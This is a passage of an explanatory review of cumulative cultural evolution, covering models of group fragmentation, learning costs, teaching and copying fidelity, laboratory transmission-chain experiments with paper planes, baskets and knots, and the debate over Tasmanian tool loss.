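| Value of *r* | Items needed to improve a level-five item | Arrangement with the most complex items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | one group of 600 |
| 1.3 | at least 8 | five groups of 120 |
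| 1.6 | 13 | ten groups of 60 |

When *r* was above 1, everybody in the undivided population copied the same successful items, so the population soon lacked variety, followed too few branches and could not go further. Sixty groups of ten also did badly because they could not keep complex items long enough to build on them. Groups of intermediate size kept more of their items and followed different branches, and visitors brought the results together.

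With ten groups and an *r* of 1.6, raising the chance of a visit from 1% to 10% made the groups more alike and reduced the complexity they reached. Copying errors sometimes helped the undivided population, because a learner who failed to acquire an item could develop a different branch.

The advantage of separation comes from the assumption that improvement needs diversity. Derex and colleagues support this assumption with research on innovation, including an analysis of 17.9 million academic papers, which found that papers drawing on unusual combinations of earlier work were more likely to have a high impact. This evidence makes it reasonable to set *r* above 1 for some kinds of knowledge, but it does not determine the value of *r*, and the best number of groups depends on that value. The groups do not have to live apart. Physicists and biologists can read each other's papers but still work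 on different problems, so specialisation can preserve variety in a well-connected population. Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge, so they would have to get their variety in some other way.

### When the problems change too

In all these models, growth is an improvement, or at least costs nothing. Winters and Charbonneau built theirs partly to remove this assumption. They represent a society's culture as a string of zeros and ones, and the problems it faces as a second string. Culture is effective to the extent that the strings match. Effectiveness, *E*, is 1 minus the number of single-digit edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. The society's resources are

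*R* = *SE* − *C*(1 − *E*)

where *S* is the length of the problem string and *C* the length of the culture string. If both are 100 digits long and 30 edits apart, *E* is 0.7 and the society produces 70 − 30 = 40 units. If they are 60 edits apart, it loses 20. A complex culture that fits its problems therefore produces more than a simple one, but it costs more when the fit is poor.

Resources determine how many changes the society can try in the next time step. Each change deletes, alters or adds one digit in either string, so a society can simplify its culture or redefine its problems as well as expand them. Problems change partly because solutions create new ones. A society that relies on fire, for example, has to find fuel and get rid of smoke. The society always adopts changes that improve the match, and adopts others with a probability that varies between simulations.

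About 98% of the runs ended because the society used up its resources. When societies accepted too many unhelpful changes, their culture matched their problems less and less well. When they accepted almost none, most surviving runs stayed simple, with strings averaging about 11 digits, because the culture and problem strings already matched so well that few changes could improve the fit. Long-lasting societies were most common, at about 11%, when societies accepted 5% of unhelpful changes to their culture and 20% of unhelpful changes to their problems.

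A few societies kept growing. Random changes repeatedly disturbed the match, and selection restored it. Selection often did this by adding digits, because there are more ways to lengthen a string than to alter or shorten it. The additional resources then allowed more attempts, so growth accelerated.

The 98% is an average over a wide range of settings, not an estimate of how often real societies fail. In many of those settings, societies accepted most changes regardless of their effect. The figure also depends on how heavily the resource equation penalises a poor match. The simulations do show that dependence between inventions need not lead to growth. When each solution creates further problems, a society can run out of resources before its next invention recovers the resources put into it.

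## How the cost of learning caps accumulation

A society can also stop accumulating knowledge because its members run out of time to learn. Someone who copies every technique perfectly still needs years to do it, and can invent only in the years that remain. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi modelled this acquisition cost by adding it to Henrich's model of a single skill and by simulating people who learn separate traits in a fixed order.

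### When higher skill is harder to copy

Henrich's α, the typical loss in copying, stays the same however skilled people become. Mesoudi made the loss proportional to the previous generation's average skill, *z*, so that the change per generation becomes

Δ = −α*z* + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

As before, β is the spread of learners' results and *N* is the number of learners. Copying losses now grow with skill, but the gain from having many results to choose from does not. Skill stops rising when the two are equal, at

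*z*ₘₐₓ = (β/α)(0.577 + ln *N*)

In Mesoudi's example, *N* is 100, α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, so the ceiling is 1.30. A population that starts from zero covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the ceiling in each generation and reaches 1.16 after ten. In Henrich's original equation, the same population would gain 0.06 per generation forever. Halving α would double the ceiling, as would increasing the population from 100 to about 17,800.

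This version has no critical population size. A population that shrinks settles at a lower level of skill, as Andersson and Read expected.

The equation gives a ceiling whenever α is above zero, but only because β is fixed. If β also grew in proportion to skill, gains would grow as fast as losses, and skill would grow or shrink exponentially depending on whether *N* was above Henrich's critical size. This alternative is plausible. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* lets the spread of learners' results grow with the amount they learn, on the grounds that more knowledge leaves more room for deviation.

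### A fixed lifetime for learning

In the equation above, α stands for both copying errors and the effort of learning, so it cannot isolate the effect of effort. Mesoudi's individual-based model can, because its learners copy without error but must spend effort to learn every trait. Traits are arranged in successive levels, and a person must know a trait at one level before learning one at the next. Each level has 100 possible traits, about half of them useless.

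Everyone has the same lifetime budget of effort, λ. People start by copying what the previous generation knew, at a cost of *c*ₛ per trait. They spend the rest of their budget trying out random traits at the next level, at a cost of *c*ᵢ per attempt. Someone who has copied *s* traits has λ − *c*ₛ*s* left, and can afford an attempt only if this is at least *c*ᵢ. Accumulation therefore stops at about

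*s*ₘₐₓ = (λ − *c*ᵢ) / *c*ₛ

In this model, any copying cost above zero sets a ceiling as long as lifetimes are finite.

In Mesoudi's main example, each learner has a budget of 1,000 units. Copying a trait uses 5 units, and each attempt at a new one uses 10. If 1,000 units represent 50 years, copying a trait takes three months and each attempt at a new one takes six. About half of the attempts fail, so a new trait takes a year on average. The table shows how a typical learner's use of time would change over the generations, ignoring differences between learners.

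| Generation | Traits inherited | Years spent copying | Years left for innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 88 | 22 | 28 |
| 5 | 137 | 34 | 16 |
| 10 | 185 | 46 | 4 |

The formula puts the ceiling at 198 traits. Copying that many takes 49.5 years and leaves time for one attempt at something new.

The model assumes that people have to learn everything in the order earlier generations discovered it. Mesoudi's best example is mathematics. British children learn arithmetic at ages 5 to 7, algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus at 16 to 18. They reach measure theory, which dates from around 1900, no earlier than 22, and even master's students learn almost nothing more recent.

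But learners can also skip much of what earlier generations discovered. People can learn decimals without first mastering Babylonian base-60 numbers. In a 2024 study reported by the UCLA Anderson Review, Esposito argues that ideas lose their value over time, so economic models may overstate how much new inventors have to learn. The limit on accumulation depends on how much of the old knowledge people still need.

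### What raises the ceiling

The formula shows how much each change would help in the example above.

| Change | Ceiling (traits) |
|---|---|
| None | 198 |
| Twice the learning lifetime | 398 |
| Half the copying cost | 396 |
| Half the innovation cost | 199 |
| Twice as many learners | 198 |

Cheaper innovation brings a population to its ceiling sooner but hardly raises it, because people near the ceiling spend nearly all their time copying.

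A larger population doesn't add levels, but it can improve the trait at each level because it is more likely to find the best of the 100 options. When learners copied the best available trait at every level, the total effectiveness of what they knew rose with population size up to about 100 people. When they copied everything from the most successful person, it rose with population size up to about 1,000 people. When they copied a random person, population size had no effect.

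Copying the best trait at each level also gave better results than copying the most successful person, who might have some poor traits among many good ones. Later generations build on those poor traits and, in this model, can never replace them. For this reason, lowering the cost of innovation sometimes reduced total effectiveness when people copied the most successful person. However, Mesoudi did not count the time learners would need to compare everybody's version of every trait.

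Mesoudi also let both costs fall as culture became more complex, since new instruments can make discoveries easier and inventions such as printing can make existing knowledge easier to learn. In these runs, culture grew slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levelled off. The copying cost started at 100 and the innovation cost at 200, which allows only eight traits. If both fell to 1, the lowest value Mesoudi permitted, the formula would allow 999. The ceiling remains only because of this minimum. That is reasonable for people, who always need some time to learn, but copying a trained AI model might avoid most of the cost.

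In Mesoudi's model, everyone has to learn the same sequence of traits from the start, so there is no division of labour. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) models people who divide a fixed learning capacity among several fields. A person who studies ten fields reaches a tenth of a specialist's level in each. But specialists with no knowledge in common find it hard to work together, so the best degree of specialisation depends on population size. A small town may need one doctor who knows a bit of everything, while New York can support doctors who treat only one part of the kidney.

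With the limit of 198 traits in Mesoudi's example, ten groups of specialists could know 1,980 traits between them if their fields were completely independent. No single field could go beyond 198, however, so specialisation does not help with a long sequence in which every step requires all the earlier ones. Specialisation also makes progress depend on cooperation. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) argues that combining technologies usually requires bringing together experts who each know only part of what is needed, and that social changes can therefore make new technologies possible.

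### How much time to spend on teaching

Mesoudi did not model teaching either. Better teaching would raise the ceiling in his model if it reduced the time needed to learn each trait, but careful teaching often takes longer. In *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, Nakata and Takezawa (2023) write that earlier modelers assumed that teaching ensures accurate copying and asked when it was worthwhile for the teacher. Nakata and Takezawa instead modeled the effect on the learner, who has less time to explore.

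In Nakata and Takezawa's simulation, a learner searches a network of 60 points for rewards, and the more distant rewards are larger. Each generation has *R* rounds. In the first *T* rounds, a teacher leads the learner along a path the teacher has found, and in the rest the learner explores alone. One round of teaching achieves little; in a test on a five-step path, fewer than 6% of learners reached the goal in the next round.

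With only 10 rounds (*R* = 10), learners had too little time to get far alone. Teaching for up to 30% of the rounds gave no lasting improvement over individual learning, but longer teaching did, and rewards rose with the amount of teaching. Longer teaching also helped at 100 rounds. The advantage disappeared at 400 rounds and reversed at 5,000, where learners who spent more than 70% of their time being taught did worse than learners who had no teacher.

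Long teaching is therefore worthwhile when learners could not get far alone in the time they have. Nakata and Takezawa suggest that laboratory experiments on teaching may disagree because some used easy tasks. The network in their model has a maximum reward, so their result does not show that teaching can raise a ceiling indefinitely.

Nakata and Takezawa also simulated immortal learners, who lost nothing in transmission because they never had to pass anything on. These learners improved much faster at first, but when *R* was 10 or 100, a line of mortal learners with enough teaching eventually overtook them. Accumulation was rare when teachers always demonstrated the best path they knew, but it did occur when they sometimes wandered from it. Nakata and Takezawa suggest that the detours encouraged students to explore. They add that a teacher who picked out only the important steps could achieve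 the same accuracy in less time, and this kind of improvement would raise Mesoudi's ceiling.

### When accurate copying evolves

A species needs accurate copying before it can build up much knowledge, but the eventual benefits of accumulation can't explain how accurate copying evolved. As Montrey and Shultz note, early models showed that accumulation would take many generations to make accurate copying a net benefit. They therefore asked when accurate copying would immediately benefit a few copiers in a population where everyone else learns alone.

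In their model, a trait has *x* features, such as the length and thickness of a spear, and each feature has an ideal value. Individual learners begin with an intuition about each feature and correct it by testing, at a cost of *c* per test. The best number of tests per feature is

*n* = √(*fv*/*c*) − *v*

Here *f* is the average distance between intuition and the ideal, so it measures how difficult the problem is. The learner's conservatism, *v*, is the number of tests that would carry as much weight as the original intuition.

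An accurate copier ends up, on average, with the same trait as an individual learner, without doing the tests. Copying spreads when its cost per feature, *g*, is less than *cn*, the cost of an individual learner's tests. With Montrey and Shultz's example values (*c* = 0.005, *f* = 0.5 and *v* = 12), individual learners make about 23 tests per feature at a total cost of 0.113, so copying must cost less than 0.113 per feature to spread.

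They identify six conditions that favour accurate copying:

- copying is cheap
- individual learning is cheap
- individual learning is frequent
- traits are complex
- problems are difficult
- behaviour is flexible, meaning that learners readily give up their intuitions.

A low cost of individual learning helps copiers, because if the cost is too high, nobody learns anything worth copying. If individual learning cost nothing, however, copying would save nothing. In the example, accurate copying can tolerate the highest cost when a test costs about 0.010 and individual learners make 12 tests per feature. Inaccurate copying does best when a test costs more than twice as much and individual learners make only four per feature.

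Complexity matters because accurate copying may require extra brain tissue, whose cost is fixed however much the animal copies. Suppose this cost is 1 and copying each feature costs a further 0.05. Copying then saves 0.063 per feature before the fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only for traits with at least 16 features. Inaccurate copying has no such threshold in the model. Montrey and Shultz suggest that these differences could explain why many species learn socially but few accumulate culture. Some of the six conditions depend on others, though, because the formula derives the frequency of individual learning from its cost, the difficulty of the problem and the learner's conservatism.

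In the simulation of brain evolution in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, fidelity is the average share of a teacher's knowledge that a learner acquires. The fidelity threshold is 0.85 for populations that start as social learners and near 1 for those that start as individual learners. At 0.85, knowledge that nobody added to would shrink to 20% of its original amount after ten generations.

The first copiers had little to copy, so individual learners took over at first, even in populations of social learners. Copying became worthwhile again only after these individual learners had built up some knowledge. High-fidelity copying alone was not enough for accumulation. Individual learners also had to be good enough to discover something useful but not so good that copying was pointless, and the environment had to make knowledge useful enough to offset the burden of large brains. Strong competition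 to reproduce hindered accumulation because it favoured large-brained individual learners, whose populations often died out.

No individual in this simulation can know more than their brain can hold, and the cost of a brain rises with the square of its size. The modellers suggest that once human brains could not grow further, people kept accumulating knowledge by dividing it among themselves, improving schooling and spending longer in education. The simulation does not include these later changes.

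### The burden of knowledge in modern science

If people must learn more before they can contribute, inventors should start later or specialise more as knowledge grows. Mesoudi cites Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2010), which found that the age at which Nobel prize winners and inventors of major technologies were most likely to make a great contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000. Over the same period, the average age at which the prize winners received their doctorates rose by four years.

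The economist Benjamin Jones had already modeled this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005; journal version 2009). In his model, inventors choose how broad a field to master, and the amount they have to learn is the field's breadth multiplied by the depth of knowledge in it. If depth doubles, they must either learn twice as much or halve the breadth of their field, and inventors with narrower fields more often need partners.

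Jones tested the model on US patents from 1975 to 1999, using the ages of 55,000 inventors. Each decade, age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the size of US teams grew by 17%. Inventors also became less likely to change fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade. The rise in both age and specialisation suggests that the depth of knowledge increased, because inventors who specialised at a constant depth should have needed less education.

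Comparisons between fields also fit the model. Jones expected inventors in deep fields to narrow their focus rather than study longer, because a field that required more study for the same income would attract fewer people. Average age at first patent was about 29 in 30 of 36 fields, but average team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs.

Later data mostly continue these trends. PatentWorld's *The collaborative turn and team size effects on quality*, a web page of patent statistics, reports that the average US patent had 1.7 inventors in 1976 and 3.2 in 2025. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) cites a study by Risha and colleagues of 2.3 million scientists, in which the share of generalists fell from 55% to 40% between 1960 and 2020.

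The most recent follow-up, *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), estimates that teams writing scientific papers grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022. The papers also covered a narrower range of topics, though the range of knowledge they cited stayed about the same or widened slightly. Larger teams explain only part of the narrowing in topics. These findings are consistent with teams of specialists pooling what they know, but they don't show how much each member had to learn.

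Rising ages are weaker evidence because they have other causes too. Clancy's *Age and the impact of innovations* reports that young scientists led 18% of one major type of US medical research grant in 1983 but about 3% in 2010. Longer training could contribute, but so could tougher competition for grants. The end of mandatory retirement for US academics in 1994 also made scientists older on average, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. Retirement rules are unlikely to explain Jones's result, since he measured the trend among people who received their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35.

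Jones also links the burden of knowledge to the falling number of patents per researcher, but he accepts that good ideas may instead be running out. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, in which learning never becomes harder. Each researcher in the model acts once per unit of time on average, either taking one step beyond what they know or copying a colleague. Copying is exact and takes one action, however far behind the learner is.

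Even if everyone knows who is ahead, progress speeds up only with the square root of the number of researchers. A community of 100 advances about 8 steps per unit of time, and one of 10,000 about 80. Innovation falls from 8% of all actions in the smaller community to 0.8% in the larger one, where researchers must spend more of their time catching up with one another's discoveries. If researchers copy colleagues at random, the formula limits progress to 1.44 steps per unit of time, however large the community is. A researcher who only innovates makes one step in the same time.

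## What laboratory experiments show about fidelity and group size

Laboratory experiments use real people instead of a modeller's assumptions about how people learn. The experimenter controls only what participants can see of earlier attempts and how long they have. The tasks are small, such as folding a paper plane, and most participants are students, but the experimenter can record what each person saw and measure whether the results improved.

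### Chains and groups

Most of these experiments use one of two designs. In one, the transmission chain, newcomers learn from the people before them, do the task and then become the source for the next newcomers. In some chains, the experimenter keeps a small group at work and regularly replaces its longest-standing member with a newcomer, so the generations overlap. Caldwell and Millen used this version in 2008, as they describe in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (2010). Ten chains of ten people folded paper planes to fly as far as possible, and another ten chains built towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay. Later members did better at both tasks, although everyone had the same amount of time.

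In the other design, a fixed group works on one task over several rounds, and members can look at one another's results as they go.

Chains test whether knowledge survives when new people have to learn it from scratch. They can also reveal what a single demonstration would miss. Young children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy even the pointless steps, but when Flynn (2008) ran eight chains of children with the same task, most chains soon dropped those steps. However, each person in a chain usually gets one short chance to learn, often from only one other person. People in a group get many chances, so groups are better suited to studying whom people copy and how they combine ideas. But because nobody leaves the group, it can't show how much knowledge is lost when one generation replaces another.

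### What learners need to see

In 2009 Caldwell and Millen used paper planes to test the common view that cumulative culture requires imitation or teaching. Some newcomers could watch others folding, some received instruction, and some saw only finished planes and how far they flew. The planes improved in every condition. However, most people have folded a paper plane before, and the creases in a finished plane show how it was folded.

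Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, repeated the comparison with a less familiar task. Participants had five minutes to make a basket from materials such as string, newspaper, drinking straws and bubble wrap, then loaded it with as much rice as they dared and carried it five metres. There were thirty chains of six people, ten for each kind of social learning, and ten other people each made six baskets alone. The breakage figures in the table exclude the first basket in each series because its maker had nothing to learn from.

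| What the builder could learn from | Series in which the last basket beat the first | Baskets that broke |
|---|---|---|
| Their own earlier baskets | 10 of 10 | 15 of 50 |
| Finished baskets and their results | 8 of 10 | 14 of 50 |
| Watching someone build | 8 of 10 | 10 of 50 |
| Advice from earlier builders | 7 of 10 | 1 of 50 |

The amount of rice the baskets carried rose in all four conditions, with no clear difference between them. Teaching made the baskets much sturdier. Chains with teaching produced six of the ten best final baskets, so teaching might have led to better baskets than the other conditions if the chains had been longer.

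People who saw only finished baskets changed the materials most from one basket to the next. By that measure they copied least faithfully, yet their baskets improved as much as anyone's. Many of the changes were probably deliberate, because people changed more when the previous basket had carried little. The conditions also differed in another way, since people who saw only the finished basket learned how much it had carried and those who watched someone build did not.

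Even young children can learn from a finished product without seeing how it was made. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (Reindl, Apperly and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 73 children aged four to six were asked to build something tall out of sticks and plasticine. Some first saw a finished tower on a three-legged base, and others also watched an adult build it. Children who saw only the finished tower built towers averaging 28.6 cm, compared with 28.1 cm for those who also watched it being built and 17.8 cm for those who saw neither. No child invented the three-legged base without seeing it, but most of those who had seen it didn't copy it, so they had evidently learned something more general about building tall towers.

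Finished products help learners less when they don't show how they were made. Wasielewski (2014) had people build weight-bearing structures from clay and reeds, whose inner parts were not always visible. Structures improved along chains in which people could watch others build, but not along chains in which they saw only the results. Unlike the basket-makers, people who saw only the results did not know how well earlier structures had performed. In a computer task in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), some players received complete recipes for useful items and others received incomplete ones. Players with complete recipes could easily reproduce the items, while the others had to work out the missing combinations.

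*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that teaching matters more for harder skills. In the experiment, 115 students had up to half an hour to tie an unfamiliar knot. Some had a finished knot and a picture of it, some also had step-by-step pictures, and some had all of these plus teaching from one of 40 fellow students who had already mastered the knot. Judges scored the results from 1 (nothing correct) to 5 (perfect).

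| Knot | Finished knot | With step-by-step pictures | With pictures and a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Bend (simple) | 4.78 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Improved Clinch (simple) | 5.00 | 4.85 | 4.80 |
| Trucker's Hitch (complex) | 3.33 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| Purcell Prusik Loop (complex) | 2.67 | 2.00 | 4.60 |

Nearly everyone tied the simple knots, so teaching could add little. Teaching helped a great deal with the complex knots, but learners with a teacher could also watch the knot being tied, so the advantage may not have come from instruction alone. The experiment covered only one step of transmission and did not test whether knots improve over generations.

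These results show that people can improve some things without imitation or teaching. They are much weaker evidence against Lewis and Laland's claim that accumulation requires a low loss rate, because most of these tasks involved little knowledge that could be lost. Someone who learned nothing from earlier baskets could still make a basket. Testing the survival threshold would require a skill that participants can't work out for themselves. Morgan and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2015 with chains that began with an expert flint-knapper. Skill declined along the chains. Spoken teaching slowed the decline, but seeing the tools or watching the knapping did not improve beginners' performance.

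### Measuring copying errors

Other experiments measure the size of copying errors. *Experimental and theoretical models of cultural evolution* (Kempe, 2014) describes one in which 200 people in 20 chains resized a picture of a prehistoric handaxe on a tablet, each trying to match the previous person's version. Errors too small to notice added up, and the chains drifted apart about as fast as a simple model of random error predicts. But the errors did not cancel out on average, contrary to the model's assumption. When the picture started out larger than the one to match, people tended to leave it too large.

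Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, put the error in this experiment at 3.43%. They compare it with a later experiment in which people made clay figurines, with errors of about 8% for experts and 15% for others. Making an object therefore seems to add much more error than judging its size, and practice seems to remove part of it. Kempe also found that 2,601 real handaxes varied less in size than accumulated errors of judgement would predict, so something must have kept reducing the differences between them.

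### More people to learn from

Enquist and colleagues predicted that a learner does better with two cultural parents than with two attempts at copying one. Eriksson and Coultas tested this in 2012 by passing stories along chains of people. More of a story survived when each person received it once from each of two people than twice from the same person.

Experiments on group size have given less consistent results. Derex, Beugin, Godelle and Raymond (2013) tested the prediction in a computer game. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net and then drew one in each of 15 rounds. Between rounds they could see how well the others had done and study one person's design. Only groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowhead, the simple task, and only they maintained the quality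 of the net, the complex one.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that whether to analyse individuals or whole groups depends on the question. The choice can matter because a group of 16 may contain one excellent net even if its average net is poor. Henrich's model predicts changes in average skill, so evidence about the best net alone would not confirm it.

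Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) compared chains with one person per generation and chains with five. Participants had to reproduce a symbol with complicated image-editing software or tie a difficult knot, using material left by the previous generation, such as written instructions or videos. With five people per generation, the symbols improved and the knot-tying skills lasted longer. Newcomers could learn from all five predecessors but mostly copied the most successful one.

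In Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, also from 2014, 80 students worked on a 100-piece jigsaw for 12 minutes without seeing the picture on the box. They were divided into ten chains of four generations, five with one person per generation and five with three. Later generations started the puzzle from the beginning but could look at the previous generation's partly finished puzzles. The average number of correctly joined pieces rose over the generations in the chains with three people per generation, but not in the chains with one.

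In 2010, Caldwell and Millen let participants learn from one, two or three people who had made paper planes, and found no advantage in having more people to learn from. But everyone had the same total time to look at the planes, so participants with more planes had less time for each.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, corrected this by allowing a minute and a half per plane. Of their 543 participants, 512 formed chains of eight generations, with one, two or four people per generation. The other 31 worked alone and made eight planes each. The table shows how much the average flight distance changed between the first and last generations.

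| Planes each person studied | Change in flight distance |
|---|---|
| Their own previous plane | +1.38 m |
| One other person's | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's | −0.23 m |

As Henrich's model predicts, the larger groups had more variety and a better best plane in the first generation, but they failed to build on it. Fay and colleagues suggest that several planes, with their flight distances and ways of folding, were too much to hold in mind at once. As evidence, they report that planes resembled those of the previous generation less when participants had more planes to study.

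That evidence is weaker than it looks. Judges rated 1,449 pairs of photographs, exactly the number needed to compare each person's plane with every plane that person had studied. Someone who copied one of four planes perfectly would still have made a plane unlike the other three, so average resemblance would fall even without copying errors.

### Why the results differ

Kempe attributes the difference between the jigsaw and paper plane results to whether people can combine what they see. A newcomer who sees part of a tree in one unfinished puzzle and part of the sky in another can use both, but a wing from one paper plane may not work with the nose of another.

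Whether learners can choose whom to copy also matters. In the two experiments with positive results on nets, symbols and knots, students knew how successful others had been and could concentrate on the best. Fay and colleagues made participants study every plane in a random order and removed the planes before folding began. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, object that this experiment does not test Henrich's model, which requires learners to choose whom to copy. The objection is fair, but real learners don't always know how successful others have been either. Extra teachers can be a burden if comparing them takes time and attention, and Fay and colleagues' experiment shows how large that burden can be even with four teachers.

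The difficulty of the task probably matters too. Almost anyone can fold a plane that flies, so an expert's example helps less than it would with a complicated knot. Fay and colleagues add that larger populations did better in experiments on invented communication systems, where people met in pairs and so had only one partner's version to evaluate at a time.

Derex and Mesoudi counted five experiments that supported an effect of group size and two that didn't. The conditions are more informative than the count, since larger groups seem to help when people can easily tell which example is worth copying or can combine several examples. This agrees with Vaesen's simulations, in which population size mattered little when learners did not choose skilled teachers.

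The experiments also test different models. In the game with arrowheads and nets, group size increased but each person still copied one member at a time, which is close to Henrich's model. In the chains, larger generations also meant more possible cultural parents, so an improvement could support either Henrich's model or that of Enquist and colleagues. The experiments with nets, symbols and knots support Henrich's assumption that people favour successful examples, and even Fay's participants copied the better planes more closely. In the jigsaw experiment, newcomers instead seem to have combined what several people had worked out. None of the experiments can confirm a critical population size in the hundreds or thousands, because the largest group had 16 members.

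### Partly connected groups

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept group size fixed and varied who could see whose work. They asked 144 students, in 24 groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Two separate lines of discovery began from the starting ingredients. After three discoveries along one line, a player could go further only by combining ingredients from both lines.

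In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each of 72 trials. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs, which worked in isolation for the first 36 trials. After that, members took turns visiting another pair for three trials at a time.

| Third discovery reached | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| On the first line | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
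| On the second line | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| On both lines | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups did better at first. But players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one line. These groups stopped improving after 35 trials on average. All seven partly connected groups that completed both lines went on to combine them. Of the five that didn't complete both, three failed because all their pairs had happened to follow the same line.

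This result supports the fragmentation model's assumption that copying success can use up the variety needed for combination. It doesn't test the other half of the model, in which small groups lose difficult skills. Players could look up the recipe for any ingredient they had discovered, so even a pair never lost a recipe, and Derex and Boyd expect isolation to do more harm outside the laboratory. The advantage also depends on the problem. Mason and Watts (2012) found that better-connected groups did better when players searched a map on which they could jump to any point at any time, so no early choice ruled out a later one.

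### One person with more time

Many experiments give a person working alone only as much time as one member of a chain. Critics say that person should get as much time as the whole chain, which would be 100 minutes if the chain has four people with 25 minutes each. In the experiments with baskets and planes, people who worked alone and made one attempt for each generation in a chain improved about as much as the best chains.

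Derex, Edmiston and colleagues made this comparison with 570 students and a computer game in which players invent tools, use them to make better tools and eventually carve totem poles. Some students played alone for four sessions of 25 minutes on separate days. Others formed chains of four, in which each person played one session, or played together in groups of two or four. After the first session, each player in a chain started with the previous player's recipes and lone players started with their own, but both had to make all the tools again.

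After 100 minutes of total playing time, the students who had played alone for four sessions scored far higher than the chains or the groups. They had become quicker at remaking their tools, and by the last session this took them 3.2 minutes. The fourth person in a chain needed 8.7 minutes, despite having fewer tools to remake. Groups lost time because their members often tried the same combinations. In groups of four, only 34% of a typical member's combinations were new to the group, compared with 39% for the fourth person in a chain.

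These chains improved from one generation to the next, but they don't meet the strict definition of cumulative culture, because one person could do better alone. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues doubt that the comparison is fair. Someone who plays for 100 minutes gets more practice than anyone in the chain, and outside the laboratory nobody can practise for several lifetimes. A person playing for that long may also get tired. Students who played alone for 50 minutes without a break tried about 210 combinations in the first half and 176 in the second.

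The experiment directly supports Mesoudi's assumption that knowledge takes longer to acquire as it accumulates. Even with exact recipes, remaking inherited tools took 20% of the session for the second person in a chain and 35% for the fourth. The experiment doesn't show where the ceiling would be, because four generations are too few to reach one. The percentages also depend on the length of the session. The fourth person's 8.7 minutes is about a third of a 25-minute session but would be less than 4% of a four-hour one. Real crafts can take years to learn, but people may then practise them for decades.

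## What the archaeological and ethnographic record shows

Archaeology and ethnography cover far larger populations and longer periods than any laboratory experiment. But nobody controlled who learned from whom, and most objects of wood, hide and fibre have rotted away. Henrich built his model around one case, Tasmania, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret that case.

### Tasmania after the sea rose

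People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia at least 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge, leaving about 200 km of water between Tasmania and the mainland. Tasmanians then lived in isolation until Europeans arrived. British colonisation devastated their societies in the nineteenth century, but their descendants still live in Tasmania. Europeans wrote most of the early descriptions of Tasmanian tools and may have left out a lot.

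Henrich estimates that the whole Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items at European contact. Men hunted with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. People on the Australian mainland also had spear-throwers, boomerangs, several kinds of net, multi-pronged fishing spears and sewn-bark canoes.

The best evidence of change comes from bone tools, which Tasmanians were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old. By about 4,000 years ago the ratio was 15 to 1, and by about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Henrich reports that bone tools also became rarer, less varied and cruder, which an increase in stone tools alone would not explain.

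He attributes these losses to a pool of only 800 to 1,000 learners, too small to sustain the hardest crafts but large enough for easier ones. In line with this, Tasmanian stone tools improved over the same period. They became smaller and finer, and people made them from stone from further away.

The dates fit Henrich's model less well. Bone tools were still common at Rocky Cape some 3,000 years after the sea had cut Tasmania off, and they took about another 3,000 years to disappear. In the model, a skill that a population cannot sustain starts to decline at once. If the decline took 6,500 years, or about 260 generations, the population must have been only slightly too small to sustain the craft. The estimate of 800 to 1,000 learners is also based on the population at European contact, thousands of years after the last bone tools.

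### Whether the change was a loss

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, rejected most of Henrich's account. They traced his contrast between 24 tools and "hundreds" to the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who first proposed a Tasmanian decline in the 1970s. Jones had compared the Tasmanian toolkit with a rough guess at the combined total for several peoples in south-eastern Australia. Collard and colleagues found like-for-like counts of the tools that five Aboriginal populations used to get food, but not of their other tools.

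| People | Tools | Parts in all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |

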